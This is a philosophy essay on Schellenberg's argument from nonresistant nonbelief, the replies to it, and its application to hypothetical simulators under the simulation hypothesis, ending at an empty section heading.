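# The problem of divine hiddenness and hidden simulators

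## Schellenberg's argument from nonresistant nonbelief

The problem of divine hiddenness, in the philosophy of religion, begins with the question of whether a good creator would stay hidden from the creatures it made. Philosophers have mostly asked this about God, whom they take to be an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly loving person who created everything else. Anyone who takes seriously the simulation hypothesis, that we are living in a computer simulation, can also ask it about the simulators, whoever made or runs the simulation. The literature on God is far larger, and most of it responds to the Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg, whose book *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993) turned the question into an argument for atheism. Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God would not leave anyone who is open to a relationship with God without the belief that God exists.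 Since some people are open to such a relationship but lack this belief, he concludes that God does not exist.

### What kind of problem it is

Religious people complained of God's absence long before anyone used it to argue that God does not exist. Hebrew texts lament it, two of the Gospels have Jesus cry out on the cross as one abandoned, and mystics write of a "dark night of the soul". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* treats this distress as an existential problem, separate from hiddenness as evidence that there is no God. Either can occur without the other. A psalmist who cries out to a silent God has no doubt that God exists. Someone who has never thought about God feels no such distress, but their nonbelief still counts as evidence in Schellenberg's sense. The term "hiddenness" makes the two problems easy to confuse. Howard-Snyder, in *Divine openness and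 creaturely non-resistant non-belief*, a critique of the argument, points out that nobody reasons from a God who hides to the conclusion that there is no God. In this debate, "hiddenness" is shorthand for the fact that some people do not believe.

Schellenberg's argument also differs from the problem of evil, the older argument that a good God would not allow so much suffering. In a world without pain or wrongdoing, nobody could argue from evil to atheism, but somebody might still argue from the fact that some people have no idea whether God exists. Some philosophers resist this distinction by widening "evil" to cover any bad state of affairs, including missing out on God.

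In *Divine Hiddenness*, Schellenberg answers that the argument depends on whether nonbelief can coexist with perfect love, not on whether nonbelief is bad. Suppose God would necessarily create a world with some good feature A, and A rules out another good feature, B. Finding B in our world would then disprove God's existence, even though B is good. It therefore does not matter that hiddenness is much milder than horrific suffering, or that God could make up for it in a happy afterlife. Hiddenness does strengthen the argument from suffering, because a person in agony for no reason she can see has a special need to know that someone loving has a reason, and many people in agony have no such assurance.

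### The argument and its history

Schellenberg has restated the argument several times. The 2015 version, slightly simplified, has four premises:

1. The love premise: if God exists, God perfectly loves every finite person there is.
2. The openness premise: perfect love is always open to a conscious, two-way relationship with every person capable of one.
3. The belief premise: if God is always open in this way, no capable person is ever in nonresistant nonbelief, because a conscious relationship requires believing that the other party exists.
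4. The nonbelief premise: nonresistant nonbelief exists or has existed.

A person is a nonresistant nonbeliever if she lacks the belief that God exists, is capable of a relationship with God, and has not shut herself off from one.

The conclusion that God does not exist follows by elementary logic. Write G for "God exists", L for "God perfectly loves every finite person", O for "God is always open to all who are capable", and N for "someone is or was in nonresistant nonbelief". The love, openness and belief premises then form a chain:

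G → L → O → not-N

N is true by the nonbelief premise, so O is false. Therefore L is false, and therefore G is false. Howard-Snyder and most other critics grant that the conclusion follows but dispute the premises.

Schellenberg treats each step from God's existence to the absence of nonresistant nonbelief as a necessary truth. On his view, God and a single nonresistant nonbeliever could not both exist in any possible world. One such person at one moment in history is therefore enough for the argument, but a critic can refute it with one possible case in which a perfectly loving God leaves a nonresistant person without belief. The conclusion can be no more certain than the premise that nonresistant nonbelief exists, which is a claim about actual people. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the argument as evidential, despite its deductive form.

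Schellenberg adopted the word "nonresistant" only in later versions of his argument. In the 1993 version, which Henry (2001) reproduces in *Does Reasonable Nonbelief Exist?*, he argued that a perfectly loving God would not permit "reasonable" nonbelief, that such nonbelief occurs, and that there is therefore no such God. By "reasonable" he meant that the nonbelief did not result from any culpable act or omission. This definition led critics to look for faults in the conduct of nonbelievers, and such faults are easy to find.

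A person can be at fault for not believing in God without having rejected God. Suppose Anna, who has a job and small children, does not believe in God and has never given the question the attention it deserves. She may deserve some blame for that, but she has not turned away from anyone, and a mother would hardly stay away from her son because he had searched for her a bit lazily. Schellenberg therefore moved in 2007 to "nonresistant" nonbelief, a wider category that includes inculpable nonbelief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God's Existence* explains. In 2015 he wrote of his older wording, "I now see this focus on culpability and inculpability as a mistake".

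### From perfect love to belief

Schellenberg argues that God, if there is one, loves Anna perfectly. He begins with the idea of an ultimate reality, which is the most fundamental fact there is, the greatest in value, and the source of the deepest human good. The God of Western philosophy is that reality conceived as a person, which makes God the greatest possible person. A person who loved Anna perfectly would be greater than one who loved her only up to a point but was otherwise the same. Theologians who place God beyond all personal categories reject this starting point, but their God is not the one Schellenberg set out to disprove.

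Schellenberg thinks perfect love for Anna would include more than benevolence (concern for her well-being). A benevolent stranger might provide for all of Anna's needs and never care to meet her, and we would not call that the fullest kind of love. Someone who loves her wants to share a life with her, both for its own sake and for the good it does her.

The openness premise derives only a modest requirement from this. To be open to Anna, God must never do or omit anything that would make a relationship unavailable to her even if she tried to have one. God need not pursue her, and must not force her. Whenever she is capable of a relationship, she can take part in it just by trying. She is capable if she has the necessary abilities, such as being able to recognise God's presence as God's, to trust and to feel gratitude. Schellenberg (2008), in *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, allows that a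 loving parent may sometimes step back, or even withdraw for a while to make a point, but insists that these are episodes within a relationship the child already has. Most critics attack the openness premise by proposing some good for the sake of which God might make a relationship unavailable.

On Schellenberg's account, only Anna's own resistance can shut her off from a relationship with God. To resist, she must want to be free of God, perhaps because she wants to live without considering God's view, or to do something she thinks God opposes. She must also act on that wish, if only in her head. She might investigate the question carelessly, seek out friends who dismiss religion and avoid those who don't, or let herself drift away from places where she could encounter the evidence. She does this freely, and it involves deceiving herself. Schellenberg compares it to closing our eyes to a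 divine light that otherwise stays on. Carelessness alone is not resistance, so an Anna who is merely busy differs from one who skimps on the evidence because she dreads what she might find, even if both have read exactly the same books.

Suppose now that Anna is capable and nonresistant, and that God has given her nothing that would lead her to believe. Schellenberg says she cannot then enter the relationship. A conscious relationship is one she recognises herself to be in, and she cannot recognise this without believing that God exists. Without that belief, she cannot take herself to hear God, feel forgiven by God, or thank God. Nor can she believe simply by deciding to, because she would know that her "belief" came from her decision and not from how things are, and so would have no reason to think it true. So long as God withholds what would convince her, she cannot enter the relationship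 by trying, and by the definition of openness God is not open to her.

Schellenberg suggests that God could do this through inner experiences of God's presence, of the kind believers already describe, spread across humanity and adjusted to what each person needs. God would not have to write messages in the stars. The experiences would not coerce anyone either, because Anna could believe in God and still decline a relationship with God.

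Henry grants that nobody believes on command but thinks this matters less than Schellenberg supposes. Anna controls which evidence she looks for and whose company she keeps. She can also follow the advice of people who report that meditating on scripture, taking communion and practising forgiveness led them to experience God, and she can do so without believing any of the creed. This may well be good advice, but following it would take months or years with no certain result, and openness requires that the relationship be available to her now. Someone who has never heard of a church also cannot follow it.

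### Can Anna relate to God without believing?

Another objection to the belief premise accepts that belief is involuntary but argues that a relationship does not require it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main cases.

Andrew Cullison imagines Bob and Julie, who fall in love online. They talk at length, confide in each other and comfort each other. Then Bob learns that computer programs can imitate human conversation so well that nobody can tell the difference. He begins to doubt that Julie exists and eventually stops believing that she does, but he hopes she is real and keeps writing to her. Julie is in fact real, and Cullison argues that the two of them have a personal relationship the whole time. He argues that if Bob can have one with Julie, Anna can have one with God.

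Trent Dougherty and Ted Poston describe two prisoners who tap on the wall between their cells. As far as each prisoner knows, the taps he hears could be a hallucination, or random noise that sounds like a pattern. Neither knows who the other might be. Each has some confidence that someone is there, though well short of belief, and they keep tapping back and forth. Dougherty and Poston think it plausible that the prisoners have a personal relationship.

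Bob's case is the weaker of the two, because his relationship with Julie began while he still believed in her, and Schellenberg claims that a relationship cannot *start* without belief. The prisoners' case avoids this objection because they never believed in each other's existence. They respond to each other intentionally, and each knows what they may be doing together. It seems stubborn to deny that they have any sort of relationship merely because each thinks the other's existence is less likely than not. Philosophers have also listed other states that might take the place of belief: hope, trust, acting on an assumption, or the weaker belief that God's existence is likely enough to act on. The belief premise is therefore probably too strong as Schellenberg words it.

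The argument is easy to repair, however. Both cases depend on some channel of communication, since Julie does write to Bob and somebody does tap on the wall. If the prisoners show that Anna could relate to God through a faint and doubtful signal, then a God who is open to her would make sure she has at least that. Schellenberg's reply, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, restates the argument at this lower level. If God is always open to a relationship, then no capable and nonresistant person ever lacks every attitude that would be enough for one. But some such people have lacked them all. An agnostic who hopes that God exists no longer counts as evidence for the argument. An Anna who lived before anybody had thought of such a being still does, because nobody can hope that a thing exists without some idea of it. One may also wonder why a perfectly loving God would leave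 the hopeful agnostic with a weaker basis for the relationship than a believer has.

Terence Cuneo's argument is meant to cover even the version of Anna who has no idea of God. He thinks God is not like a human partner. Anna can experience God through the world without knowing it, and what she does for other people can count as done for God, as in Matthew's Gospel, where those who fed the hungry learn that they were feeding Christ. If so, the exchange between Anna and God goes both ways, and she need not be aware of it at all. In a related proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Yadav (2020), Anna shares in God's mind and will by caring for creation and delighting in it. She is conscious of this communion, but not *as* communion with God.

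Cuneo's case does not strictly contradict the belief premise, which concerns conscious relationships. It suggests that a loving God might be satisfied with a relationship the other person is not conscious of, and so it challenges the openness premise. Schellenberg objects that the case assumes God would be satisfied and does nothing to prove it, which seems fair. A father might pay anonymously for his daughter's schooling and take pleasure in her kindness to people she does not know are his friends. This arrangement involves a good deal of love. But if he could tell her who he is at no cost to either of them, and never does, it is natural to ask why, and the answer will have to be a reason for hiding.

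### Are there any nonresistant nonbelievers?

In 1993 the nonbelief premise looked like the safe one, and most reviewers accepted it with little scrutiny. Schellenberg supports it with several kinds of nonbeliever, any of whom could be Anna. She could be an honest seeker who becomes an agnostic or an atheist, or who arrives at a religion without a God. She could have lived in ancient China, in a culture that, according to Schellenberg, had no idea of a personal God, or been a hunter-gatherer before recorded history. She could also be a former believer who was happy in her faith, examined the evidence because she took that faith seriously, and found that she no longer believed. Schellenberg remarks that if this former believer resists anything, she resists losing her belief. There are also the hundreds of millions of nonbelievers in the secular West. For the premise to be false, every one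 of them must have been resisting God since they became capable of a relationship with God.

Henry doubts that any nonbelief is reasonable, because a question as important as God's existence calls for an active search, and few people make one, academics included. Those who seem to have searched may be deceiving others or themselves. Henry adds that to rule out self-deception, Schellenberg must point to people with an exceptional passion for truth, like Pascal or Socrates. But such people never stop looking, so they would never settle for the view that the evidence is evenly balanced.

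The dilemma is clever, but it proves little about Anna. Even if she never stops looking, she does not believe *while* she looks, and the openness premise covers every moment at which she is capable of a relationship with God. Henry anticipates this objection and replies that God might have good reason to let a free inquiry run its course. That may be true, but it concedes her nonbelief and offers an excuse for it. The rest of Henry's case shows that many nonbelievers have been slack, which is different from being resistant. Schellenberg changed his term to "nonresistant" largely in answer to critics of this kind.

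Ebrahim Azadegan's denial is more sweeping, since he argues that all nonbelief may be culpable. Everyone has done wrong, he says, and wrongdoing breeds desires that conflict with what we would have to do if God existed. These desires bias us when we weigh the evidence. His account is somewhat plausible for some educated sceptics, but such bias cannot explain the nonbelief of the hunter-gatherer, who is not weighing evidence about God. The account also fits the grieving former believer badly, since her desires pull towards belief. And if everyone sins, sin alone cannot explain why Anna doubts while her equally sinful neighbour believes.

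Nonbelievers may be resisting God without knowing it. Psychologists have found that people predict poorly how they would respond to new evidence, and Miles Andrews uses this to question the nonbeliever who is sure that a sign would convince her. In *The God Who Reveals*, a Christian reply to Schellenberg, Wiley argues that nobody can prove she is nonresistant, because nonresistance is a private state of mind. By that standard nobody could prove that she is in love or in pain either. We judge such things from what people say and do, and though we sometimes err, the objection would need us to be wrong about every nonbeliever who seems nonresistant. Schellenberg's argument about early humans doesn't depend on judging private states of mind. He argues that they could not have resisted God, because resisting God involves thinking about God, and nothing in their picture of the world would have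 led them to do so. Wiley responds that such a worldview might itself have filtered out evidence that God had left for them. But people don't choose the worldview they are born into, so missing evidence because of it is not freely shutting God out. Wiley's reply works only by changing the meaning of "resistance".

The only denial of nonresistant nonbelief that could cover all of Schellenberg's cases comes from scripture and Protestant theology. Paul writes in Romans that people have clearly seen God's invisible qualities since the creation of the world and are without excuse. John Calvin held that everyone has a *sensus divinitatis*, an inborn sense of the divine. Jonathan Edwards attributed nonbelief to "a dreadful stupidity of mind" for which people are themselves to blame. If all this is true, there are no nonresistant nonbelievers. A Christian who is already sure of it can consistently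 reject the nonbelief premise. Someone still asking whether God exists needs independent support for it, and demographic data count against it. Saudi Arabia is at least 95 percent theist and Thailand at most 5 percent, according to figures Stephen Maitzen cites in his own argument for atheism. If all nonbelievers were suppressing knowledge of God, people would have to do so about twenty times more often in Thailand than in Saudi Arabia, which is hard to believe.

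Matthew Braddock has found a little independent support for denying that nonresistant nonbelief occurs. He draws on the cognitive science of religion, which suggests that humans are predisposed to several supernatural beliefs that together could plausibly lead a person to believe in a high god, a powerful deity above any others. If so, early humans may not have been as godless as the hiddenness literature assumes. This is the most interesting of the denials because evidence could bear on it. Still, people can be predisposed to a belief without holding it, and Braddock claims only that many early humans might have believed in a high god, while Schellenberg's argument requires only one who did not.

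Some nonbelievers surely do resist God, but even their nonbelief may be a problem for the theist. If Anna turned from God because religious people hurt her badly when she was young, her nonbelief is resistant, so Schellenberg's argument does not cover it. Philosophers who write on religious trauma, including Michael Rea and Michelle Panchuk, have raised such cases as a separate problem, since it is not obvious why a God who loves her would let her learn of God that way.

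## Reasons a loving God might have for staying hidden

A critic can grant that Anna is a nonresistant nonbeliever and still reject the openness premise by naming a good for which a loving God would leave her without belief. The good must be worth what Anna loses in the meantime, and God must be unable to bring it about without hiding.

To refute the openness premise, a critic would need only one possible case in which a loving God has a reason to stay hidden. Explaining the nonbelief that actually exists is much harder, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that several reasons might together explain it, with different ones applying to different people.

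### Free moral choice

Richard Swinburne values the freedom to choose between right and wrong. He argues that if God's existence were plain, people would want so much to please God and would be so afraid of punishment that temptation would have little effect on them. John Hick similarly thought that people must begin at an "epistemic distance" from God, in a world where God is not obvious, to become good through their own efforts.

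Schellenberg answers that believers with little doubt about God still sin, as the apostle Paul did. Swinburne concedes that someone like Paul can commit minor sins, though not grave ones. Paytas (2019), in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, thinks this concession badly weakens the argument, and it is hard to disagree.

Paytas finds a better argument in Immanuel Kant. Kant imagines a man who claims he cannot control his lust. If a gallows stood outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had given in, he would admit that he could control it. Kant then imagines a prince threatening him with the same gallows unless he slanders an innocent man. He cannot be sure that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He thereby discovers that he can act against even his desire to live, simply because doing so is right. On Paytas's reading, respect for morality begins with this kind of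 discovery, and there is no virtue without it.

If the man were certain that a just God rewards the righteous and punishes slanderers, refusing the prince would be the prudent choice. He might still give in out of weakness, so he would remain free to sin. But he would never see duty as a real sacrifice, so he would never learn that he can act from motives other than self-interest. Kant compares human conduct under such conditions to a puppet show.

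This argument is much stronger than Swinburne's, but it doesn't justify as much hiding as there is. Kant is writing about knowledge as certain as sight, whereas Schellenberg asks only that Anna believe. If she believed as firmly as an ordinary churchgoer does, she could still stand before the gallows and wonder whether she was about to lose everything. Kant's argument also requires her to expect God to reward or punish her, and people can believe in a loving God without believing in heaven or hell. At most, then, God has a reason to withhold certainty, or to keep quiet about the afterlife.

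Timing is also a problem. On Paytas's account, Anna needs to be ignorant of God only when she first experiences the conflict between duty and self-interest. Paytas adds that some people may need the struggle for longer, which is possible, but Anna may still be ignorant of God at eighty, and it is hard to see why she would need it for that long. Maitzen (2006), in *Divine hiddenness and the demographics of theism*, asks what has happened to the freedom of the many believers who say they are as certain of God as of anything. If certainty ruins moral growth, God has failed to protect theirs.

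### Better motives

Howard-Snyder starts with cases where loving people make themselves unavailable. An addict's family may refuse to see him because their help lets him keep using. Howard-Snyder asks whether God could have a similar reason even before a relationship with Anna has begun, when she first becomes capable of one.

Perhaps a nonbeliever would welcome God, but only because her upbringing disposed her to. God might then prefer that she first make this attitude her own by holding on to it against competing desires. Or perhaps she developed the attitude herself, but out of fear of being alone or a wish to please her friends. God might prefer that she first come to want the relationship for better reasons, such as God's moral beauty. Schellenberg cannot reply that she could do this later, as a believer, because God wants her to do it *before* she believes.

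Howard-Snyder includes "before" in his definition of the good, which makes it logically impossible to get that good without God hiding. He then uses a story about Mary and Joe to argue that the order matters. A friend has praised each of them to the other, and they are keen to meet. Then Mary learns that Joe is drawn to her partly because she knows useful people, though he doesn't realise it. Nobody would think less of her affection if she waited a while to meet him.

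That seems true of Mary, but Joe knows that Mary exists and can ask himself what he wants from her. It is unclear how Anna could improve her motives for wanting to know someone she doesn't believe in, and if she is a prehistoric hunter-gatherer, she has never conceived of such a being. Mary also has to protect herself from being used, while God has nothing to fear from Anna. If a father found out that his small daughter loved him mainly for the sweets, he wouldn't move out to wait for her motives to improve.

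Howard-Snyder stresses that his case does not describe people in the middle of life, and that God would wait only for a time, with an eternity of love to follow. If the case is possible, it is enough to refute a premise that allows no exceptions. But it does little to explain why someone who has looked for God for forty years has not found God.

### Responsibility for one another

Swinburne also thinks Anna's ignorance gives her neighbours something worth having, the "awesome choice" of whether to help her find out who made her. Nobody would have this responsibility if everyone already believed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who have built on this idea. Travis Dumsday argues that friends grow closer by working towards a shared aim, so believers who bring others to God deepen their own friendship with God. Dustin Crummett extends the responsibility to whole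 communities, whose members can make God's presence easier or harder to experience by how they worship and treat one another.

This idea has some appeal. We accept that children depend on their parents for food and schooling, and a world in which nobody could fail anybody else would probably be shallower. But Anna is the one who suffers when believers neglect their responsibility.

Blanton (2023), in *Divine hiddenness, the demographics of theism, and mutual epistemic dependence*, also doubts that God needs to hide for this purpose. If God did not hide, believers would have plenty of other ways to help or fail people, and they could still try to win over those who resist God. God could give everyone the bare belief that God exists and leave believers to spread further truths, such as whether God exists in time. If Anna lived before there were any believers, nobody could have told her that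 God exists.

### Resentment and presumption

Perhaps God hides to protect Anna from her own reaction. If she learned of God now, she might resent God for the evils she has seen, envy God's greatness, or treat the experience of God as a drug. Blaise Pascal worried about presumption. A person who found God too easily, he thought, would not recognise how wretched life is without God, and so would not come to God humbly. Dumsday adds that wrongdoing is worse in someone who knows of God, so hiding may be a form of mercy. All these proposals assume that belief would cause the bad response or worsen it.

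Schellenberg replies that a direct encounter with God's love could soften even the most embittered person. Howard-Snyder objects that God would then be replacing that person's attitudes without giving her any say, which would make her love a sham. But people often soften when others treat them kindly, and we don't call their affection a sham.

A bigger problem for these proposals is that believers respond badly too. Religious people resent God and presume on God's favour, yet God has not kept them from believing. If God hides from Anna to prevent her from being presumptuous, God has not done the same for a great many presumptuous believers. Resentment also need not harm a relationship with God, since a psalmist who accuses God is still talking to God.

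### Could believers have these goods anyway?

Schellenberg replies to all these proposals that God could provide the goods in question, or others like them, within a relationship. Paul, for example, struggled with temptation as a believer, and believers can examine their motives, become humbler and help one another to know God better. Mystics who describe a "dark night of the soul" feel God's absence while still believing, so the deeper longing for God that some philosophers suggest this absence brings doesn't require nonbelief. Even if some good did require nonbelief, Schellenberg thinks God would not sacrifice a relationship with a created person for it, because that relationship is the greatest good the person can have.

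Luke Teeninga rejects this last step in *Divine hiddenness and the problem of no greater goods* (2021). He argues that God need not choose between the relationship and the lesser good, because God could merely delay the relationship. Losing the greater good temporarily may then yield more value overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relationship starting now is worth 10 units a year to Anna, while one that starts after twenty years of nonbelief is worth 11. She loses 200 units during the delay and makes them up in the first two hundred years of the better relationship. If she lives forever, the delay leaves her better off overall.

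Teeninga is right that God could have reason to postpone the greatest good. But in an example like this one, Anna benefits overall only if there is an afterlife, and hiding must be the only way to get the eleventh unit. The reasoning also justifies too much, because over an eternity any lasting improvement, however slight, would outweigh a lifetime of nonbelief, or even a lifetime of torture. We would hesitate to call a father loving if he disappeared for his daughter's whole childhood because it would make her slightly happier as an adult.

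Hiding might also be good in itself. Some people would prefer that God not exist, because they value their privacy and independence. According to Lougheed's *On the Axiology of a Hidden God*, a hidden God could let them experience these goods while also giving them the benefits of God's existence. However, they would feel that they had privacy without actually having it, since God would still know their every thought. Lougheed concedes that we cannot tell whether such a world would be better than one in which God's existence is obvious.

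### Reasons we cannot know

A critic of the hiddenness argument need not name God's reason for staying hidden. According to skeptical theism, we cannot tell whether God has good reasons unknown to us. Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson apply this view to hiddenness, as does Howard-Snyder. If they are right, then even if every reason philosophers have thought of so far fails, that is weak evidence that God has none.

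Schellenberg replies that this begs the question. If his premises are true, a loving God would not permit nonresistant nonbelief for the sake of any good, known or unknown. Anyone who has grounds for the premises therefore also has grounds for ruling out unknown reasons. Howard-Snyder finds this perplexing, because an open-minded person would want to consider the unknown reasons *before* accepting the premises.

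Which of them is right depends on what kind of claim the openness premise is. If openness were part of the meaning of perfect love, as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor", unknown goods could not affect the premise. But the example of the addict's family suggests that love can give someone a reason to withdraw, and whether that reason outweighs openness then depends on what else is at stake. Schellenberg can point out that the family withdraws within an existing relationship, but he would still have to show that no comparable reason could arise before a relationship begins. Skeptical theism therefore weakens the claim that openness is a *necessary* truth.

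Skeptical theism is less effective against arguments about probability. Paul Draper responds to skeptical theism about suffering by arguing that God is no less likely to have unimaginable reasons for never permitting the suffering than for permitting it, so we should go by the reasons we know. Marsh (2013) adopts this response in *Darwin and the Problem of Natural Nonbelief*, and the same seems true of hiding. Skeptical theism may also create a problem for believers. If they cannot tell whether God has a reason to hide from Anna, they may also be unable to tell whether God has a reason to deceive them. Philosophers still disagree about how far this skepticism extends.

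### If God's love is not like ours

Michael Rea thinks Schellenberg's argument goes wrong earlier, when it models God's love on a good parent's. According to much of Christian tradition, God is transcendent, so far beyond human comprehension that we cannot work out what God would do by asking what a good parent would do. Rea adds that God may have a distinct personality, which silence might express. He also says that people can still experience God's presence through the Bible and the liturgy, but these do not help Anna the hunter-gatherer, who has neither.

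Rea concludes that hiddenness counts against certain ways of understanding God, not against God's existence. Anderson and Russell (2021), in *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*, reply that it will usually count against both. In their example, you think there is a 1/2 chance that Aisha will give you no flowers, and a 1/6 chance each that she will give you roses, daisies or tulips. Then you learn only that she isn't giving you roses. The chances of daisies and tulips each rise to 1/5, but the chance of getting any flowers falls from 1/2 to 2/5. Similarly, a believer who rules out a God whose love would lead to disclosure, and changes nothing else, should become more confident that God is transcendent *if* God exists, but less confident that God exists.

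A believer can avoid this loss by having independent grounds for thinking that God, if real, is transcendent, and Rea appeals to scripture and tradition for such grounds. To test this, Anderson and Russell imagine a prophet who announces that God is transcendent. She is reporting the truth if God exists and guessing if not. Suppose first that she has no idea how many people believe in God. In their example, she is then equally likely to make the announcement whether or not God exists, so it isn't evidence against God, and it leads us to expect that God would be hidden. Now suppose she calls God transcendent because she has noticed that many people fail to find God. Her announcement then counts against God exactly as much as hiddenness does. Anderson and Russell think real scripture and tradition are more like the second case.

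Rea's view also has a more personal drawback. If Anna's religious mother cannot infer from God's love that God would want Anna to know of it, she can hardly infer that God will comfort either of them. She can still say that God loves them, but she can conclude much less from this than she thought.

### The pattern of nonbelief

Some philosophers argue only that the nonbelief we observe is less likely if God exists than if God does not, which makes it evidence against God. Naming a possible reason for hiding does not answer this argument, because the reason may still be improbable.

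Evidence of this kind could be stronger than it looks. Anderson and Russell illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that if God exists, there is a 1/6 chance that some people don't know it and a 1/10 chance that some people suffer. Suffering would then surprise a theist more. If God doesn't exist, the chance of suffering is 1/2, but the chance that some people don't know God exists is 1, because nobody can know a falsehood. Suffering is therefore five times likelier if there is no God, and ignorance of God is six times likelier.

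Maitzen's evidence is the gap between Saudi Arabia, where nearly everyone is a theist, and Thailand, where hardly anyone is. The countries had 26 million and 65 million people when he wrote, too many for the gap to be chance. If God hides from people to improve their motives or spare them presumption, we would expect those people to be scattered around the world, as deaf people are. The suggestion that God values religious diversity doesn't explain the gap either, because there is so little diversity *within* either country. If there is no God, the accidents of culture and politics easily explain the clusters. Maitzen also avoids the objection that we can't see into any particular nonbeliever's heart, because his argument is about whole populations.

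Before he developed his own argument from nonbelief, Jason Marsh proposed that God knows which people would freely reject God in this life whatever God did, places them where they won't hear of God, and wins them over after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategy "more than a little bit offensive", since it implies that whole populations consist of people who would have turned God down.

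Max Baker-Hytch gives a better answer: God may want us to depend on one another for knowledge. We learn most things from other people, and we tend to trust those who are similar to us or whom our community admires. Religious beliefs are hard to check by observation, so they will form clusters. God would have reason to make us this way because it lets us trust each other, share responsibility for what others know and develop intellectual virtues. Baker-Hytch also assumes that nobody's eternal fate depends on what they believe when they die. If all this is right, the clusters are about as likely if God exists as if he doesn't.

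Unlike most of the other reasons for hiding, this answer predicts the pattern Maitzen describes. Blanton objects that God could have made an exception for belief in God. People in every country believe that other people have minds. If belief in God came as naturally, we could still depend on one another for nearly everything else and keep the goods Baker-Hytch lists. Baker-Hytch therefore needs some further good that requires belief in God to depend on other people. An obvious candidate is responsibility for one another's knowledge of God, but believers could have much of that even if belief in God came naturally.

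Marsh's own argument concerns prehistory. He calls nonbelief "natural" when it comes from the physical or biological structure of the world and is generally outside human control. Many early humans, including some with minds like ours, apparently had no concept of God and believed only in limited and sometimes mean spirits. This would be surprising if God had wanted a relationship with them, but much less surprising if nature is indifferent to what anyone believes. Marsh adds that evolution by natural selection helps explain their nonbelief, and that natural selection is itself more likely if there is no God, since God could have made minds in many other ways.

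Kevin Vandergriff replies that these people played a meaningful part in history because their religious ideas eventually developed into theism. That may be so, but it means that Anna the hunter-gatherer helped prepare a relationship for other people to enjoy.

Braddock's evidence about humans' religious predispositions threatens Marsh's argument more than Schellenberg's, because Marsh's depends on natural nonbelief having been common. Marsh's argument is weaker if more early humans believed in something like God. It is hard to say how many did, since prehistoric people left no writing.

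## What a simulator's silence would show

Schellenberg's argument and most of the replies to it concern a creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly loving. If we live in a computer simulation, its makers may be none of these things. That affects what their silence could prove and what could excuse it.

### Why anyone takes simulators seriously

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this possibility in 2003. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, sets it out clearly. Imagine a civilisation with as much technology as the laws of nature allow. Its members could cheaply run "ancestor simulations", which are detailed simulations of people in more primitive societies. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, gives a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times every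 second. If simulated people are conscious, those with experiences like ours could vastly outnumber the unsimulated ones, and we could not tell which kind we were. At least one of these three claims would then be true:

1. Almost all civilisations die out or stall before they reach this level.
2. Almost all civilisations that reach it run few ancestor simulations or none.
3. We are probably living in a simulation.

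According to Greene, Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which makes the chance that we live in an ancestor simulation about one in three. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), the philosopher puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25 percent or more. He thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that conscious, human-like simulations are possible and, if they are, at least a 50 percent chance that somebody will create many of them. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) puts the chance that we are in a simulation at only 0.1 to 1 percent.

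Some of the doubt is about consciousness. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on biology, for example on electrical oscillations in living neurons, which a computer could represent without having. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that someone who gives each of the two steps in his own argument only a 10 percent probability is still left with a 1 percent chance that most human-like beings are simulated.

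Bostrom's argument counts only people with experiences like ours, and people whose simulators had revealed themselves would have different experiences. Estimates based on it therefore already account for the simulators' silence. The remaining question is what we could learn from that silence about the simulators, if there are any.

### Is a simulator a god?

Schwitzgebel thinks a simulator would count as a god. A simulator exists outside our space and could go on existing if our whole world ended. Simulators might be able to pause us without our noticing, return us to an earlier moment, copy us or change the laws of nature. "If Zeus is a god, then our simulator is a god", Schwitzgebel writes, even if the simulator is a foolish teenager playing games in a basement in their own world. On this view, someone can be a god relative to one world and an ordinary person in another.

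Chalmers disagrees because he thinks a god must be worthy of worship, and "No possible being is worthy of worship". He includes the God of the Bible, whom he would admire but not feel bound to worship. A Christian response, *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, objects that he offers little support for this view beyond his own intuition. Chalmers prefers to compare a simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who made our world but not the whole of reality.

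Schwitzgebel thinks the disagreement is about terminology, and he is right as far as hiddenness is concerned. Anna may have a maker who could tell her that she has one, whether or not she ought to worship that maker.

### Schellenberg's argument applied to simulators

No philosopher seems to have published a full version of the hiddenness argument about simulators, so the one that follows is a reconstruction.

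Schellenberg's argument is hard to apply to simulators because of its premise about love. He derives God's love from the idea that God is the greatest possible person, but a simulator needs only a good enough computer. We therefore have to assume that the simulator is loving, which limits the conclusion. In one version of his argument, Schellenberg first concludes that there is no perfectly loving God, then adds that God, if real, would be perfectly loving, so there is no God. With simulators we can take only the first step, so we could show at most that there is no perfectly loving simulator, which few people expected to exist.

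The openness premise should be amended to cover only simulators who can make themselves known. If God's perfect love would seek a relationship, a simulator's presumably would too, but a simulator, unlike God, may be unable to make one available. A mother in prison who has no way of contacting her son may love him as much as any other mother.

The belief premise applies to simulators too, with the same weakness and the same fix. One complication is that Anna's religious mother prays to whoever made the world, so if a simulator is listening, she may already have some relationship with them. But she believes she is speaking to someone perfect who made everything, and a loving simulator would presumably want to correct her. Anna doesn't pray, so she has no such relationship anyway.

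The nonbelief premise is much easier to defend for a simulator than for God. To resist a simulator, Anna would have to want to be free of one and act on that wish, and until recently hardly anyone had the idea of a simulator. Calvin thought that everyone is born with a sense of God, but nobody claims that we are born with a sense of a simulator. Resistance also doesn't plausibly explain the nonbelief of everyone who has the idea now. Chalmers, for example, does not believe that we live in a simulation, but he has cheerfully speculated that the simulators might reveal themselves and show us the source code.

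If these amended premises are true and we live in a simulation, then nobody running it is both perfectly loving and able to make themselves known to us. The simulators might still be decent people.

### Deception and suffering

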